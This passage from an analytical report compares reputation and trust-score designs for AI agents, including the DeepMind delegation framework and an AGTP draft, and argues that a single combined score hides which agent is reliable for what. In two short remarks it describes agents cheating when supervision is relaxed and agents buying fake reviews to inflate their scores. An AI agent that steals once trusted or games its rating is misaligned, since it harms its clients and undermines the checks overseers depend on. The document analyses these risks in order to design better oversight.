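Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, an agent's public history, from trust, a client's private decision about a particular task. Besides the ledger of completed tasks, they consider signed credentials for specific skills and scores for how clearly and safely an agent works. An agent with a poor reputation would face spending limits and mandatory oversight, while one with a high reputation would "operate with minimal intervention". Reducing oversight this way saves effort when the main risk is incompetence,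 but when the risk is theft, it relaxes supervision at the point where cheating can be most profitable, according to Gatta and colleagues' model. The DeepMind framework partly addresses this because it also requires deposits and calls for human approval before high-stakes actions.

Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, takes credit ratings as a model. AGTP is a proposed protocol for communication between agents, and the document is an early draft by one person that the IETF has not endorsed. A rating company would give each agent a signed score from 0 to 1. Companies could add components of their own, but the draft defines five:

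- "provenance", which here means how well someone has verified the agent's identity, and not how it produced a particular output
- attestation of the software it runs
- behaviour, such as how often it exceeds its permissions or budget
- reputation among other agents, which the draft reserves for later
- compliance with the rating company's policies

Each company would choose its own formula. New agents would start with a score between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the 50% that the beta estimate gives. Each score would include the time it was calculated. The draft recommends that a score used for a purchase be no more than 30 seconds old, but a score that recent can still be based on old evidence.

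None of these five components measures how often the agent's work was correct, although a company could add one that did. The closest measure is the behaviour component's count of rejected confirmations on earlier delegated tasks. An agent that respected every permission and stayed within its budget could keep most of its score while repeatedly writing incorrect patches.

The designs have had very different amounts of testing.

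| Design | Stage | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | In public use | Measured by Xiong and colleagues on three blockchains |
| The six repairs to ERC-8004 | Proposal | Some parts exist in other software, but nobody has tested the full set |
| AgentValve | Prototype | Simulated attacks and a network built from Ethereum data |
| Deposits in *Tempting the Agent* | Theory | Proofs and numerical solutions, with no market data |
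| AgentReputation | Concept | An invented example |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | Concept | No tests |
| AGTP trust score | Early draft | No tests of the score |

### Whether one number is enough

Suppose a rating company averages two components, verified identity and the share of correct patches. Agent A has a fully verified owner (1.0) but only half its patches are correct (0.5). Agent B has a doubtful owner (0.5) but all its patches are correct (1.0). Both get 0.75, so the rating doesn't show which agent has the verified owner or which writes the more reliable patches. A user who wants a correct patch and will test it in isolation should choose B. A user who must hand over the company's payment credentials may prefer A, because a court could find its owner.

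A different formula doesn't solve this, because any formula has to favour either the decision about payments or the one about patches. Hood recommends against a simple average, because it lets a high value on one component make up for a low value on another, and suggests that weak identity or attestation should lower the whole score. That is sensible for payments, but it would also push B below A for the user who only wants a correct patch.

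A combined score is also as easy to manipulate as its weakest component. With five equally weighted components, an agent that bought reviews to raise its peer reputation from 0.2 to 1.0 would raise its total score by 0.16. The reviews could cost a few cents at the prices on Base.

A single number can summarize the evidence when all of it concerns the same question. The odds rule can combine a track record, a test result and a review into one probability that the patch is correct, because each has a measurable ratio for that question. Verified identity would have a ratio near 1, unless agents with verified owners turned out to write better patches. An AGTP score of 0.78 doesn't mean a 78% chance of any particular outcome, so the user can't use it as a prior.

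The draft encourages rating companies to publish the components along with the total. In its example, an agent with a total of 0.78 has 0.95 for identity, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for behaviour and 0.85 for compliance, with no value for peer reputation. If the company had added a component for correct work, a user could look at that instead of the total.

For the invoice bug, a much more useful entry would be that 14 of the agent's last 18 billing patches passed hidden tests, with all 18 written since its latest model update. The beta estimate from that record is 75%, which the user can take as a starting point before running the tests.
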